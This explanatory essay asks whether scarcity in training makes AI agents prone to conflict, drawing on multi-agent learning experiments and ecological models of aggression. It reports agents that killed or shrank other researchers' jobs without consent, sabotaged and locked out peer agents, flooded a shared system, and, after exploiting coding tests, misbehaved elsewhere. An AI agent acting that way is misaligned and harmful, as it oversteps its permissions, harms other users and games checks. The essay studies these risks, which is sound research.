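# Does Resource Scarcity in Training Make AI Agents Prone to Conflict?

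## What the question means and what would answer it

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on what it has observed. Many agents learn by practice in a training environment, and whoever builds that environment decides how many resources it contains, such as apples in a simulated field, computing power for a team of agents, or customers in a simulated market. The question is whether agents that learn where there is too little for everyone come to attack, exclude or exploit one another, and whether they continue to do so when resources are plentiful.

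Scarcity here means less of a resource than the agents present could use. A designer can create it by reducing the amount of the resource, slowing its renewal, or adding competitors. These methods are not interchangeable, because adding competitors also makes agents encounter each other more often, which could increase the number of fights even without scarcity.

Scarcity can also do harm without any fighting. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied AI agents that decide, at each moment, only whether to try for a shared resource. When too many try at once, they overload the system, and the severity depends on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. No agent has to attack another for this to happen, so a poor result for the group is not in itself evidence of aggression.

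### Where the worry comes from

Concern about AI and competition is a few years old. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that people who select against selfishness may see their agents lose out to more selfish ones built by others. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that training could favour aggression, spite and similar traits where, for example, several agents must control a limited resource. They also ask whether the effects of training persist in tasks outside it, and judge that such questions "remain largely unanswered". Looking ahead to the AI companies' next round of training, Anderson warned in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that competitive tasks of the "go make money" sort might lead to conflict and exploitative strategies.

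The answer matters because agents that work for different people increasingly share resources, which will sometimes run short. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives the examples of researchers' agents that draw on one budget of tokens (the units of text companies use to meter AI use) and patients' agents that book through one system. If shortage makes agents aggressive only while it lasts, the people running the system can add capacity or ration it better. But extra capacity will not remove a lasting effect of shortage in training, so the remedy in that case has to be in the design of the training.

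### Two ways to compete

Ecologists distinguish two ways in which animals compete for food, and stray dogs at a feeding site in Morocco show both. For *Cofeeding at rich clumped food patches in free-ranging dogs* (2025), Berghänel, Lazzaroni and colleagues filmed the dogs as local people put out slaughter waste. Some of it lay in small piles about 40 centimetres across, and a single dog nearly always took such a pile for itself. This is interference competition, in which competitors directly keep each other from the resource by attack, threat or exclusion.

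The rest lay in one large pile on a metal plate 1.4 metres long, where the dogs ate side by side in a dense crowd. If a dog stops to fight there, the others keep eating, so the way to get more food is to eat faster. This is scramble competition, in which competitors affect each other only by using up the resource first. The top-ranking dogs were less aggressive when the crowd at the big pile was larger. The study was small (eight feedings, 17 dogs), and the scramble was not pure, since a dog's rank and social bonds still affected whether it got to the plate.

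*Challenging the contest vs. scramble dichotomy in social competition* (Fowler, Arseneau-Robar and colleagues, 2025), a study of wild vervet monkeys in Uganda, equates interference with "contest" competition and scramble with "exploitation" competition. It describes the two as ends of a continuum, with a tipping point that depends on factors such as the size of a food patch and how long the food takes to handle, so scarcity alone does not determine which side of that point a group falls on.

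Software agents already scramble for scarce resources, and the results can be ruinous. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with automatic requests, 30 a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

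In the token-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, 4 to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, shared a budget too small for all their jobs. A software tool let any agent kill or shrink another's job. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models did this without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per episode and Claude Opus 5 never did. Because the budget fell short of demand by design, we cannot tell from these figures how much of the interference the shortage caused.

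That caution is needed because agents can sabotage each other without any shortage. Anthropic also told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents began killing each other's processes and locking each other out. Their instructions were incompatible, so no amount of extra computing power would have resolved the conflict.

### What a trained agent has learned

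Much of the evidence on training comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is a policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. For a given observation, a policy can assign probabilities to different actions, such as a 90 per cent chance of moving towards an apple and a 10 per cent chance of firing at a rival.

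In multi-agent reinforcement learning several agents learn this way in one shared environment, each from its own reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives the quantity that each agent $i$ learns to maximise:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \cdots \big]$$

Here $r_{i,0}$ is agent $i$'s reward at the first step, $r_{i,1}$ is its reward at the next, and so on. Each reward depends on the state of the environment and every agent's action at that step. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes.

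This sum does not include the other agents' rewards, so agent $i$ neither gains nor loses from a rival's loss as such. But the rivals' actions do affect it, because it cannot eat an apple that a rival has eaten. If knocking a rival out of play for a while leaves more apples, and those apples are worth more than any reward agent $i$ loses by attacking, learning will tend to favour the attack, even without hostility. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner can even treat the other agents as part of its environment, in which case it treats a rival like any other obstacle.

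### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Scarcity makes agents prone to conflict" could mean any of the following:

1. Scarcity raises aggression while it lasts.
2. Scarcity in training raises aggression later on, in environments where the resource is plentiful.
3. Scarcity in training produces a general hostility that reaches tasks unrelated to the resource.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, and support for one does not automatically extend to the next. For example, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied language-model agents in a simulated market. An agent's odds of sending a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high when its stock was in the lowest quarter for that run. That estimate is shaky, because when the labels were based on three AI judges together, it fell to 1.10, which is compatible with no effect.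 Even if the higher figure is right, it describes how agents respond to a shortage they are in, and is not evidence of how a shortage in training would have affected them.

A case that is harder to interpret comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), where agents gathered apples that could run out. They first learned to tag one another when apples were scarce. Tagging removed the victim from play for a time. As training continued, they came to do it "in situations of greater and greater abundance". This looks like a habit learned under scarcity that persisted when apples were plentiful. But the agents were still learning, and tagging may have increased their reward even then, because with fewer harvesters, those left could collect more freely and with less risk of exhausting the supply.

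The difference between claims 1 and 2 is the difference between conditional aggression and a disposition. Conditional aggression varies with the current state of the resource, while a disposition is a tendency that an agent carries from one environment to another. Hammond and colleagues use "disposition" in a similar sense, for traits that can be largely independent of an agent's particular goals and still affect how it pursues them.

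The worry about training is that hard conditions leave agents more aggressive even when conditions are no longer hard. An agent whose attacks stop when food returns does not have a disposition to attack in that sense. It would still have one in the ordinary philosophical sense, because it keeps the rule "attack when food is short" even when food is plentiful, just as a glass is fragile while it sits unbroken on a shelf.

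Conditional aggression can still be harmful. Anderson argues that context-dependent misbehaviour can be dangerous because many copies of a model may begin misbehaving together. A shortage in a shared budget would be such a context, since every agent that draws on the budget faces it at about the same time.

### The crossover test

A crossover test can tell the two apart by training some agents under scarcity and others under abundance, then testing each group under both conditions. The table shows one possible result, using invented numbers, in attacks per 100 steps.

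| | Tested in scarcity | Tested in abundance |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Trained in scarcity** | 12 | 9 |
| **Trained in abundance** | 4 | 1 |

Reading along a row shows the effect of present conditions. Both groups make three fewer attacks per 100 steps when the resource is plentiful, which supports the claim that scarcity raises aggression while it lasts. Reading down a column shows the carry-over from training, which is the difference in aggression between scarcity-trained and abundance-trained agents tested in the same environment. In abundance, this difference is 9 − 1 = 8 attacks per 100 steps, so scarcity-trained agents remain far more aggressive than abundance-trained agents, even though they attack a little less than they do in scarcity.

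If the scarcity-trained agents instead make 12 attacks in scarcity but only 1 in abundance, and everything else stays the same, carry-over in abundance is 1 − 1 = 0. Their aggression is then conditional on scarcity. They learned to fight over scarce food, but they behave as if they had also learned that fighting over plentiful food is a waste of time.

In this altered case, the left-hand column still shows a gap of 8, because the abundance-trained agents attack only 4 times per 100 steps when food is short. That gap might exist only because they never had the chance to learn how rewarding an attack can be. So the abundance column is the one to look at for a lasting effect.

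A study that tests each group only where it trained would miss all this, because it would find 12 attacks against 1 in both versions of the example. The best-known result in the field comes from this sort of comparison. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) found that agents in Gathering, an apple-collecting game, learned more aggressive policies where apples were scarcer.

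Even with all four cells filled in, the results may not give a clear answer. Learning has to be off during the test, or the agents will adapt to their new surroundings and the results will reflect both old and new training. How quickly any carry-over fades once learning resumes is also worth measuring, but separately. It would also help to test both groups against the same opponents, because if scarcity-trained agents meet only each other, some of their attacks may be retaliation.

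A subtler problem is that an agent that has never seen a field full of apples may behave oddly there simply because its policy had no practice with one. If it fires its beam at empty ground as often as at rivals, "aggression" is probably the wrong word. The experimenter also needs several training runs of each kind, because two runs with identical settings can turn out differently. Each trained population counts as only one observation of the effect of training, no matter how many attacks it makes.

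Testing for general hostility also requires a task that has nothing to do with the scarce resource. Agents from a simple apple game cannot be tested this way, because they can only move about and fire a beam. Language models can, since the same model may compete for a budget and later review somebody's code. There is some precedent for bad behaviour spreading to unrelated tasks. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to exploit coding tests went on to misbehave in unrelated safety tasks. However, those models had not been made to compete for anything scarce.

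## Theory from ecology: when scarcity makes fighting worth its cost

While food is scarce, animals have more reason to fight over it. But fighting takes time and energy and can end in injury, and a very small meal may not be worth that. Since the 1960s, ecologists have modeled when fighting is worthwhile, and their models give different predictions for what happens when food is very short. Much of the difference comes from assumptions that the designer of a training environment also has to make, such as what an attacker loses by attacking and whether the victim can leave.

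### Economic defendability

Some birds defend large territories, while others defend little more than a nest. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), Brown attributed the difference to competition and economic defendability. Competition in his sense amounts to scarcity, and it intensifies as the population grows or the supply shrinks. Economic defendability means that an animal defends a resource only when the gain outweighs the time, energy and opportunities lost and the risk of injury.

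Competition for food is not enough to make animals defend feeding territories. Brandt's cormorants fish in the open sea, where no bird can keep the others out, so Brown argued that they could not evolve such territories however intense the competition became. They defend only the nest and a few feet of bare ground around it.

A male sage grouse, by contrast, could guard a patch of food, but food is so plentiful in the breeding season that the effort would be wasted. Plenty of one resource can leave animals free to fight over another, and male sage grouse fight over mating instead. Birds with blood-stained plumage are a common sight on their display grounds.

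Brown was writing about natural selection, which favours behaviour that leaves more offspring. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, which favours behaviour that earns more reward, provided that the downsides of fighting reduce that reward. An injury that doesn't reduce a simulated agent's reward will not deter it from fighting.

Later models used the principle to predict the food levels at which animals should start and stop defending a territory. In an early field test, *Threshold model of feeding territoriality* (Carpenter and MacMillen, 1975) compared the energy in the nectar that flowers produced over 24 hours with the energy budgets of territorial and non-territorial Hawaiian honeycreepers. The results fitted the model. Nectar production mattered more to whether birds set up territories than pressure from intruders or the spacing of the flowers did.

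### Two thresholds, and what happens when attack is free

Suppose four animals share food that arrives at a rate of $a$ units a day. Each can eat at most 5 units. One of them can either scramble with the others or keep them all away, which costs it 3 units a day in effort. Its net intake is then:

$$\text{defending: } \min(5, a) - 3 \qquad\qquad \text{scrambling: } \min\!\left(5, \tfrac{a}{4}\right)$$

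The gain from defence is the extra food the animal eats by keeping the others out, and defence is worthwhile when that gain is more than 3.

| Food arriving ($a$) | Defender eats | Scrambler eats | Gain from defence | Worth a cost of 3? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | breaks even |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | yes |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | breaks even |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 | no |
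| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 | no |

So defence is worthwhile only when $a$ is between 4 and 8. Below 4, even the whole supply is too small to justify the effort. Above 8, the animal does well enough by scrambling, and it gains nothing by guarding the surplus because it cannot eat more than 5 units. The relation between food and aggression is therefore dome-shaped, with little aggression when food is very scarce, most at intermediate abundance and little again when there is more than enough. Experiments on fish have found this pattern.

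We can miss the upper threshold if we check only whether a defender's net gain is positive. At $a = 20$ a defender still nets 2 units, but a scrambler gets 5.

If defence has no cost, the gain in the fourth column stays the same, but any gain above zero is enough. Defence is then worthwhile at every $a$ below 20, with no lower threshold. At $a = 2$, where a cost of 3 made defence pointless, a defender now eats four times as much as a scrambler. For any cost $c$ below 3.75, defence is worthwhile when $a$ is between $4c/3$ and $20 - 4c$. With $c = 1$, that range is about 1.3 to 16. The two thresholds meet at $c = 3.75$, and at that cost or higher, no amount of food makes defence worthwhile.

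In this model, whether extreme scarcity makes animals more or less aggressive therefore depends on how much they lose by attacking. In some of the apple-gathering games, agents lose almost nothing by firing the beam. Those games should lack the peaceful left-hand side of the dome, and if aggression kept rising as apples got scarcer, that would be partly because agents lose so little by firing.

### When rivals can fight back

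The example assumes that the other three animals accept being chased away. Hinsch, Pen and Komdeur (2012), in *Evolution of defense against depletion of local food resources*, criticise the models of territory size that grew out of Brown's idea for the same reason. Those models work out the owner's best behaviour but ignore the intruders' choices, which can change both the cost of defence and its chance of success.

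Game theory puts those choices back in. In the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, two animals meet over an item worth $V$. A hawk fights for it. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. If two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that costs $C$. The average payoffs are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
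|---|---:|---:|
| **Hawk** | $(V - C)/2$ | $V$ |
| **Dove** | $0$ | $V/2$ |

If a share $p$ of the population are hawks, a hawk's expected payoff exceeds a dove's by

$$p\,\frac{V - C}{2} + (1-p)\,\frac{V}{2} = \frac{V - pC}{2}.$$

This is positive as long as $p$ is below $V/C$, so hawks spread until they make up that share of the population, or all of it once $V$ reaches $C$. With $V = 2$ and $C = 8$, a quarter of the animals are hawks. If hunger makes the same item worth 6, the share rises to three quarters. Fights, which happen only when two hawks meet, rise from 1 in 16 meetings to 9 in 16. The average payoff is 0.75 in both cases, because the added losses from fighting cancel out the food's added value.

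Here scarcity makes animals fight more, whereas in the threshold model they give up when resources fall below the lower threshold. One reason is that scarcity shrinks the prize in the threshold model, while in this use of the hawk-dove game the prize stays the same size and hunger makes it worth more. A scrap that a well-fed dog ignores may keep a starving one alive. Both effects can occur at once. If a meal is a third of the size but each bite is worth three times as much, $V$ is unchanged.

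Many simulated agents do not get hungry. If every apple is worth one point, an agent gains the same from an apple however many it has already eaten. Scarcity will not raise $V$ in such a game unless the designer adds something like hunger, for instance by ending the episode for an agent that has not eaten.

The models also charge for aggression differently, and this seems to me the deeper disagreement, since it survives even if nobody is hungry.

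The defender in the worked example spends 3 units every day regardless of what the others do, whereas a hawk loses anything only if it meets another hawk. When a hawk meets a dove, it takes the whole item without a fight, so the share of hawks never falls to zero as long as the item has any value. The threshold model suits resources that an animal has to patrol, and the hawk-dove game suits those it can take with a threat.

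Scarcity can also encourage fighting by making time less valuable, because an animal that avoids a fight finds little food in the time it saves. Vahl, van Doorn and Weissing, in *Why do foragers fight for food?*, an unpublished manuscript, modelled foragers that spend their time searching for food, handling it or fighting over it. An item was worth 10 units of energy, and a fight cost each side 1 unit and some time. When food was hard to find, a strategy of always being aggressive took over, regardless of how many competitors there were or how peaceful the population was at the start.

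When food was easy to find, constant aggression lasted only if the foragers met very often. When food was moderately easy to find and encounters were frequent, the outcome depended on the population's history. It could settle on constant aggression, or on a convention in which only the holder of the food (or only the challenger) was aggressive, so nobody fought. At high densities, the conventions left everyone better fed, but a single animal in an aggressive population could not gain by adopting one. A population made aggressive by scarcity could therefore stay aggressive after the food supply partly recovered, because aggression would still be the best response to aggression. However, Vahl and colleagues ran the model with only one set of costs and assumed that backing down costs nothing.

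### Fewer meals or smaller meals

Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003), in *Resource defense in a group-foraging context*, tried to reconcile the threshold and hawk-dove approaches because their predictions differed so much. Resource defence theory, which grew out of economic defendability, typically predicts that aggression peaks at intermediate levels of food abundance and competitor density. Earlier game-theoretic models predicted that aggression would rise with the number of competitors and fall as food became more abundant.

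In their own model, one animal finds a clump of food and others arrive to contest it. If the contests are always between two animals, aggression rises with competitor density, as in the earlier games. If several animals can challenge for the same clump, both the benefits and the costs of defending it increase with density, and aggression rises and then falls. The two traditions' predictions can therefore agree on competitor numbers, but they still differ on food. In this model, aggression always increases as clumps become scarcer, with no lower threshold.

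That prediction is about the number of clumps, and the size of each clump has a different effect. In a follow-up paper, *Distraction Sneakers Decrease the Expected Level of Aggression within Groups*, Dubois, Giraldeau and colleagues (2004) report that the 2003 model, like other two-strategy games, produces many more hawks when the contested food is worth more, because the cost of fighting is then relatively small. If a designer halves the food in an environment, aggression in this model should therefore increase if there are half as many clumps, but decrease if each clump is half the size.

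In *Fighting for Resources*, Dubois and Giraldeau (2005) found that more clumps led to more frequent aggression, the reverse of the 2003 result. They had changed an assumption by separating the decision to attack for another animal's food from the owner's decision to resist. They argued that the two animals face different economic problems.

| | More competitors | More clumps of food | Richer clumps |
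|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold models | dome | dome (for food abundance in general) | dome (for food abundance in general) |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2003 | rise if contests are pairwise, dome if several can challenge | fall | rise |
| Dubois and Giraldeau, 2005 | dome | rise | rise that levels off |

The table shows how often aggression occurs, but Dubois and Giraldeau also predicted how aggressive individuals would be. They expected members of larger groups to be slightly less aggressive, even while the frequency of aggression is still rising. They also expected very rich clumps to make individuals less aggressive. An experimenter who counts attacks and one who measures how fiercely each agent attacks could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same population.

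I would not put much weight on either prediction about the number of clumps.

Dubois and Giraldeau judged that most experimental findings agreed with their model, but called for experiments that test its predictions explicitly. Vahl and colleagues compared eight models of this family and found that the conflicting results often came from small differences in what the animals could choose to do. In the 2003 model, for example, others always discover a forager that has food, but that forager never comes across food held by another.

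Unlike the simpler games, the model in the 2004 paper lets a third animal eat the food while two hawks fight. Dubois and colleagues call such animals distraction sneakers. The Moroccan dogs at the big pile of slaughter waste faced a similar problem. With sneakers in the model there are fewer hawks, and the share of hawks falls as the group grows, because more challengers mean longer fights and more food lost. Small, poor clumps again attract few hawks, because the food left after the finder's first mouthfuls is rarely worth a fight.

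Fulmars, a kind of seabird, may be an example. A large fish carcass draws a crowd that scrambles for it, but a bird can carry a small one away, and the owners of small carcasses get into intense fights with intruders. The intensity of the fighting there depends on whether the winner can take the carcass out of the other birds' reach.

### Clumping, predictability and numbers

Total food is only one of the things that decide whether defence pays. Goldberg, Grant and Lefebvre (2001), in *Effects of the temporal predictability and spatial clumping of food*, list five others:

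- how clumped the food is in space
- how clumped it is in time
- whether the good places stay the same
- whether the good times stay the same
- how many competitors there are

They tested two of these on wild Zenaida doves at a harbour in Barbados, keeping each patch at 40 millilitres of seed. The seed lay either in a square 8 centimetres across or scattered over a square 6 metres across. Sometimes it appeared at two o'clock every afternoon, and at other times it appeared at irregular hours and not every day.

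The doves were most aggressive when the seed was both clumped and predictable, and neither condition raised aggression significantly without the other. The amount of seed did not change. If an experimenter makes food scarce by removing all but one patch, the agents may fight more mainly because the food is now in one place, rather than because there is less of it.

Adding competitors can make defence either more or less worthwhile. It shrinks each scrambler's share, which makes defence more attractive, but it also gives a defender more animals to chase away. In the worked example, suppose there are 8.5 units of food a day and defence uses up 1 unit for each rival. With one rival, scrambling is better (4.25 units against 4). With two, defence is better (3 against 2.83). With three, scrambling is better again (2.13 against 2), even though food per head has fallen with each added rival.

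The doves showed a similar pattern when the seed was clumped. Aggression peaked at about four or five birds and then declined, but it rose again in groups of more than about twelve, which no theory at the time predicted. Goldberg and colleagues suspected that in small groups a dominant dove tried to keep the whole patch and gave up as intruders multiplied, while in dense crowds no bird could keep the patch, but the doves jostled and fought as they shared it. If that is right, the threshold models and the hawk-dove models may each be correct about a different kind of fighting. The evidence for this explanation is weak because the experimenters did not control how many doves turned up.

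### Defence starting from peace

Most of these models assume an item or a patch that an animal can own. Apples scattered across a field are harder to own, and a rival there does harm mainly by eating the ones nearby. Hinsch and colleagues asked whether animals that start out entirely peaceful would evolve to attack each other over this kind of depletion.

Their simulated animals lived in a square world with 50,000 items of food. Whenever an animal ate one, another appeared elsewhere, so the total never fell. The researchers varied the spread of the food, the cost of a fight and the number of animals. Raising the number of animals from 250 to 4,000 cut the food per animal from 200 items to 12.5. Animals that had gathered more energy left more offspring, and small random mutations changed how aggressive the offspring were.

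In the basic version, aggression evolved only where food was patchy. Where food was spread evenly, the animals stayed peaceful even if fighting used no energy directly, because the time lost in a fight outweighed the benefit of driving off one neighbour. On patchy food, aggression fell when fights used more energy and when crowding left less food per animal, unless the animals could use an arbitrary difference in role to settle who gave way.

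Small changes to the rules overturned these results. When animals could decide whether to attack based on how close a rival was, defence evolved where food was evenly spread too. When losers could choose how far to run, aggression disappeared from the patchy worlds, because losers moved only a short way and kept eating, so winners gained almost nothing. Where food was evenly spread, losers ran a long way because there was food everywhere, and attacking them became worthwhile at low and medium densities.

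The cost of fighting also had a less simple effect than in the worked example. In one version, the challenger moved first and the other animal then chose whether to fight or flee. When food was patchy, challengers mostly avoided contests if the cost of a fight was low, but attacked nearby rivals if it was very high. The victim could see what a fight would cost and usually fled, so the attacker seldom bore that cost. Raising the cost of a fight can therefore encourage attacks if it deters the victim more than the attacker. A cost that the attacker bears every time, whether or not the victim resists, does not encourage attacks in this way, and it is the kind of cost that produced the lower threshold.

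## When training would turn conflict into a lasting trait

The ecological models predict when fighting is beneficial at a given level of food. An agent that followed them perfectly would stop attacking once food became plentiful enough, so its carry-over would be zero. If aggression lasts, either the agent has failed to adjust or it still has a reason to attack. It might fail to adjust because it never trained with plentiful food, or because a rule that accounts for the food supply isn't worth the added effort. It might still have a reason to attack because the other agents are attacking, or because the designer rewarded agents for beating each other.

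### Missing experience

Most modern policies are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually adjusts these parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that improves the agent's score. Only situations that come up in training contribute to those nudges.

Suppose an agent trains in a field where it never sees more than three apples at once, and where it pays to tag any rival nearby. Either of these rules would serve it equally well:

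- tag whenever a rival is near
- tag when a rival is near and fewer than ten apples are in view

The rules produce the same action in every situation the agent meets in training, so they earn the same reward, and nothing favours the one that mentions apples. In a field with thirty apples in view, an agent with the simpler rule would keep tagging. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives a human parallel in which evolution left people with a strong appetite for sugar and fat, which makes them prone to obesity where food is plentiful.

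But a lack of experience with abundance explains erratic behaviour there better than it explains aggression. If attacks earned slightly less reward with three apples in view than with none, the network may have learned to attack less as apples increase. If that trend continues to thirty apples, the agent could hardly attack at all. An agent trained in a poor field also gets some practice at abundance if it sometimes meets a rival beside a full tree. Adding a few abundant episodes to training would help test the explanation. If the aggression in abundance soon disappears, lack of experience was probably the cause.

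### The cost of a conditional rule

An agent with practice in both conditions might still learn to attack regardless. Suppose a share $s$ of its encounters with rivals happen in scarcity, where an attack gains $a$, and the rest happen in abundance, where an attack loses $b$. The agent could attack every time, or only when some cue, such as the number of apples in view, suggests scarcity. If the cue is wrong with probability $e$ and using it costs $k$ per encounter, attacking every time earns more when

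$$s\,a\,e + k > (1-s)\,b\,(1-e).$$

The left side is what the agent loses by relying on the cue, both from missing attacks it should have made and from using the cue itself. The right side is what it gains by avoiding pointless attacks.

With $s = 0.9$, $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $k = 0$, attacking every time is better than following the cue if the cue is wrong more than about 5 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, half of all signs of abundance are false because scarcity is so common. Attacking despite such a sign is then equally likely to gain 2 or lose 1, which is a gain on average. If the agent spends only half its time in scarcity, the cue can be wrong up to a third of the time and still be worth using. An agent that sees only a small window around itself can easily have cues this unreliable, since three apples could be the last in the field or the edge of an orchard.

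The cost $k$ could matter even with perfect cues. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton simulated players that faced two kinds of game and lost some payoff for each separate fixed action they used. A player could instead apply one general attitude to both games, represented by $\alpha$, the weight it put on the other player's payoff. A negative $\alpha$ amounts to spite, because such a player will give up some of its own payoff to make the other worse off. When the penalty for separate actions was large enough, populations settled on a single $\alpha$ for both games.

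In some runs, players' actions seriously harmed others in one game and slightly helped them in the second. The population became spiteful once the harmful game made up about a tenth of play, and making that game more common hardly changed $\alpha$ further. The players were therefore also spiteful in the game where they could have helped each other.

In the same model, the population became altruistic when harm and help were equally strong and equally common. The spiteful result also depends on the model penalising each separate action 200 times as heavily as the ability to work out a best response. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this ratio might look unrealistically large, but defend it on the grounds that an animal has to learn a new habit for each situation and recognise when to use it.

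A neural network faces no such penalty unless its designer adds one. If the number of apples is among its inputs, gradient descent may need to change only a few parameters to make the agent attack less when there are more apples, provided that training includes both scarcity and abundance. Learning how to behave in abundance still takes practice, and if one episode in a thousand is abundant, only about a thousandth of training provides it. Unreliable cues therefore seem to be a bigger obstacle for trained agents than the complexity of the rule.

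### When the others still attack

A population that scarcity has made aggressive may stay aggressive when food recovers, as in the foraging model of Vahl and colleagues. The table shows how this can happen, using invented payoffs for one agent that meets one rival.

| | Rival is peaceful | Rival attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Scarcity: attack** | 3 | 1 |
| **Scarcity: stay peaceful** | 2 | 0 |
| **Abundance: attack** | 4 | 2 |
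| **Abundance: stay peaceful** | 5 | 1 |

When resources are scarce, attacking gives an agent a higher payoff whatever its rival does. In abundance, an agent does better by matching its rival's behavior, so attacking remains the better choice as long as more than half of its rivals attack. Agents that trained together in scarcity all enter abundance as attackers. If one of them stops attacking, its payoff falls from 2 to 1, and further learning will tend to make it aggressive again, even though each agent would get 5 if they all stopped together.

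The model in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) has a similar tipping point. Players who follow conditional rules and punish defectors die out if they start below a certain share of the population, and settle at a stable share if they start above it. Deducting a small amount from their payoffs for using those rules lowers the stable share, so such a deduction can make this problem worse.

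A population's starting point may matter for language models too. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which groups of models played a repeated social dilemma under the same rules, and later generations inherited successful strategies. Groups of Claude models cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout, GPT-4 groups started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60 per cent. These models are old, and the experiment did not compare scarcity with abundance, so it supports only the general point that groups under the same selection can end up with different levels of cooperation.

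This kind of aggression is a property of the group more than of any one agent. An experimenter might move one scarcity-trained agent into a peaceful group. If the agent stops attacking, it was responding to its old neighbours. If it keeps attacking, that may be because it never met peaceful neighbours in training, which is again a lack of experience.

Abundance can also remove the trap, because an agent driven from one tree can eat from the next. Suppose a peaceful agent that meets an attacker in abundance gets 3 instead of 1. An agent then gets more by staying peaceful, whatever its rival does, and continued learning should end the fighting.

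### Reward for beating others

Suppose a designer scores each of $N$ agents by its own payoff minus the average payoff of the other $N-1$. An agent can pay $c$ to cut one rival's payoff by $d$. Its own payoff falls by $c$ and the rivals' average falls by $d/(N-1)$, so its score changes by

$$\frac{d}{N-1} - c.$$

Spite raises the score when $d/c$ is greater than $N-1$. With $d = 3$ and $c = 1$, it changes the score by +2 in a group of two agents, zero in a group of four and about −0.67 in a group of ten. In a larger group, harming one rival lowers the rivals' average less, but the attacker still loses the full $c$.

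The result also depends on the scoring rule and the kind of attack. An attack that sets every rival back by $d$ at once changes the attacker's score by $d - c$, however many rivals there are. And if the designer keeps only the top scorer, the agent in second place may gain a great deal by hurting the leader, even when there are many rivals.

This cause of conflict is different from scarcity. The amount of food does not appear in the condition, although it could affect $c$ and $d$. Two agents under this scoring rule can have as much reason to harm each other in a full field as in a nearly empty one, so they have no reason to learn to stop when food is plentiful. An agent that learns from its own payoff alone would lose $c$ by harming its rival, unless the harm brought it something later.

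When the prize is fixed, it is hard to tell whether scarcity or relative reward is causing conflict. If two agents divide ten apples, every apple one gains is an apple the other loses, so an agent that gets more apples also gets further ahead. The same is true of language models that compete for an audience's votes. To separate the causes, an experimenter could let agents give up some of their own reward to destroy apples a rival has already collected. Relative reward gives them a reason to do this, but scarcity alone does not if those apples would only have added to the rival's score.

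Hammond and colleagues also distinguish these causes. They say competitive training could favour vengefulness, aggression and spite, either because developers select agents on relative performance or because the agents have opposed objectives, as in a contest over a limited resource. They think evolution plausibly selected for such traits in humans. They list as an open question whether relative reward makes agents more prone to conflict than absolute reward does. They add that a willingness to punish defectors often sustains cooperation, though they consider vengefulness a crude way to achieve that.

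The formal work they cite supports narrower claims. *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences* (Possajennikov, 2000) shows how spite can spread even when selection depends only on a player's own payoff. In one version of the game, two players take amounts $x$ and $y$ from a common stock, and each unit is worth $10 - x - y$, so the more one takes, the less the other's share is worth. The stable attitude there is spiteful, with $\alpha = -1/3$, where $\alpha$ is the weight a player puts on the other's payoff.

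| | Earns against a selfish player | Earns against a spiteful player |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Selfish player** | 11.1 | 9 |
| **Spiteful player** | 12 | 9.4 |

The spiteful player does better against either opponent, so spite spreads, and everyone ends up with 9.4 instead of 11.1. Its advantage arises because a selfish opponent knows the spiteful player will take a lot and responds by taking less. This only works if the players know each other's preferences. When they don't, only selfish preferences are stable, as Possajennikov found in a related working paper, *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*. DiGiovanni and colleagues found that spite is also no longer the only stable outcome if players can also commit to taking a fixed amount regardless of what their opponent is like.

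*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models machines that divide their output between consumer goods and new machines running the same software. Small copying errors create some machines that build slightly too many of their own kind. If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, low prices drive those machines out. If buyers have only noisy signals, however accurate, the penalty for a very small deviation is too weak to offset its faster copying. The only stable outcome is then for machines to make only more machines. This result concerns self-promotion, and no machine in the model attacks or spites another.

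*Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) describes altruism within a group evolving together with spite towards a rival group. If AI agents trained in competing teams developed the same traits, an experimenter who tested them only with their own teammates would find them cooperative and miss their spite towards rival teams.

### Is training like natural selection?

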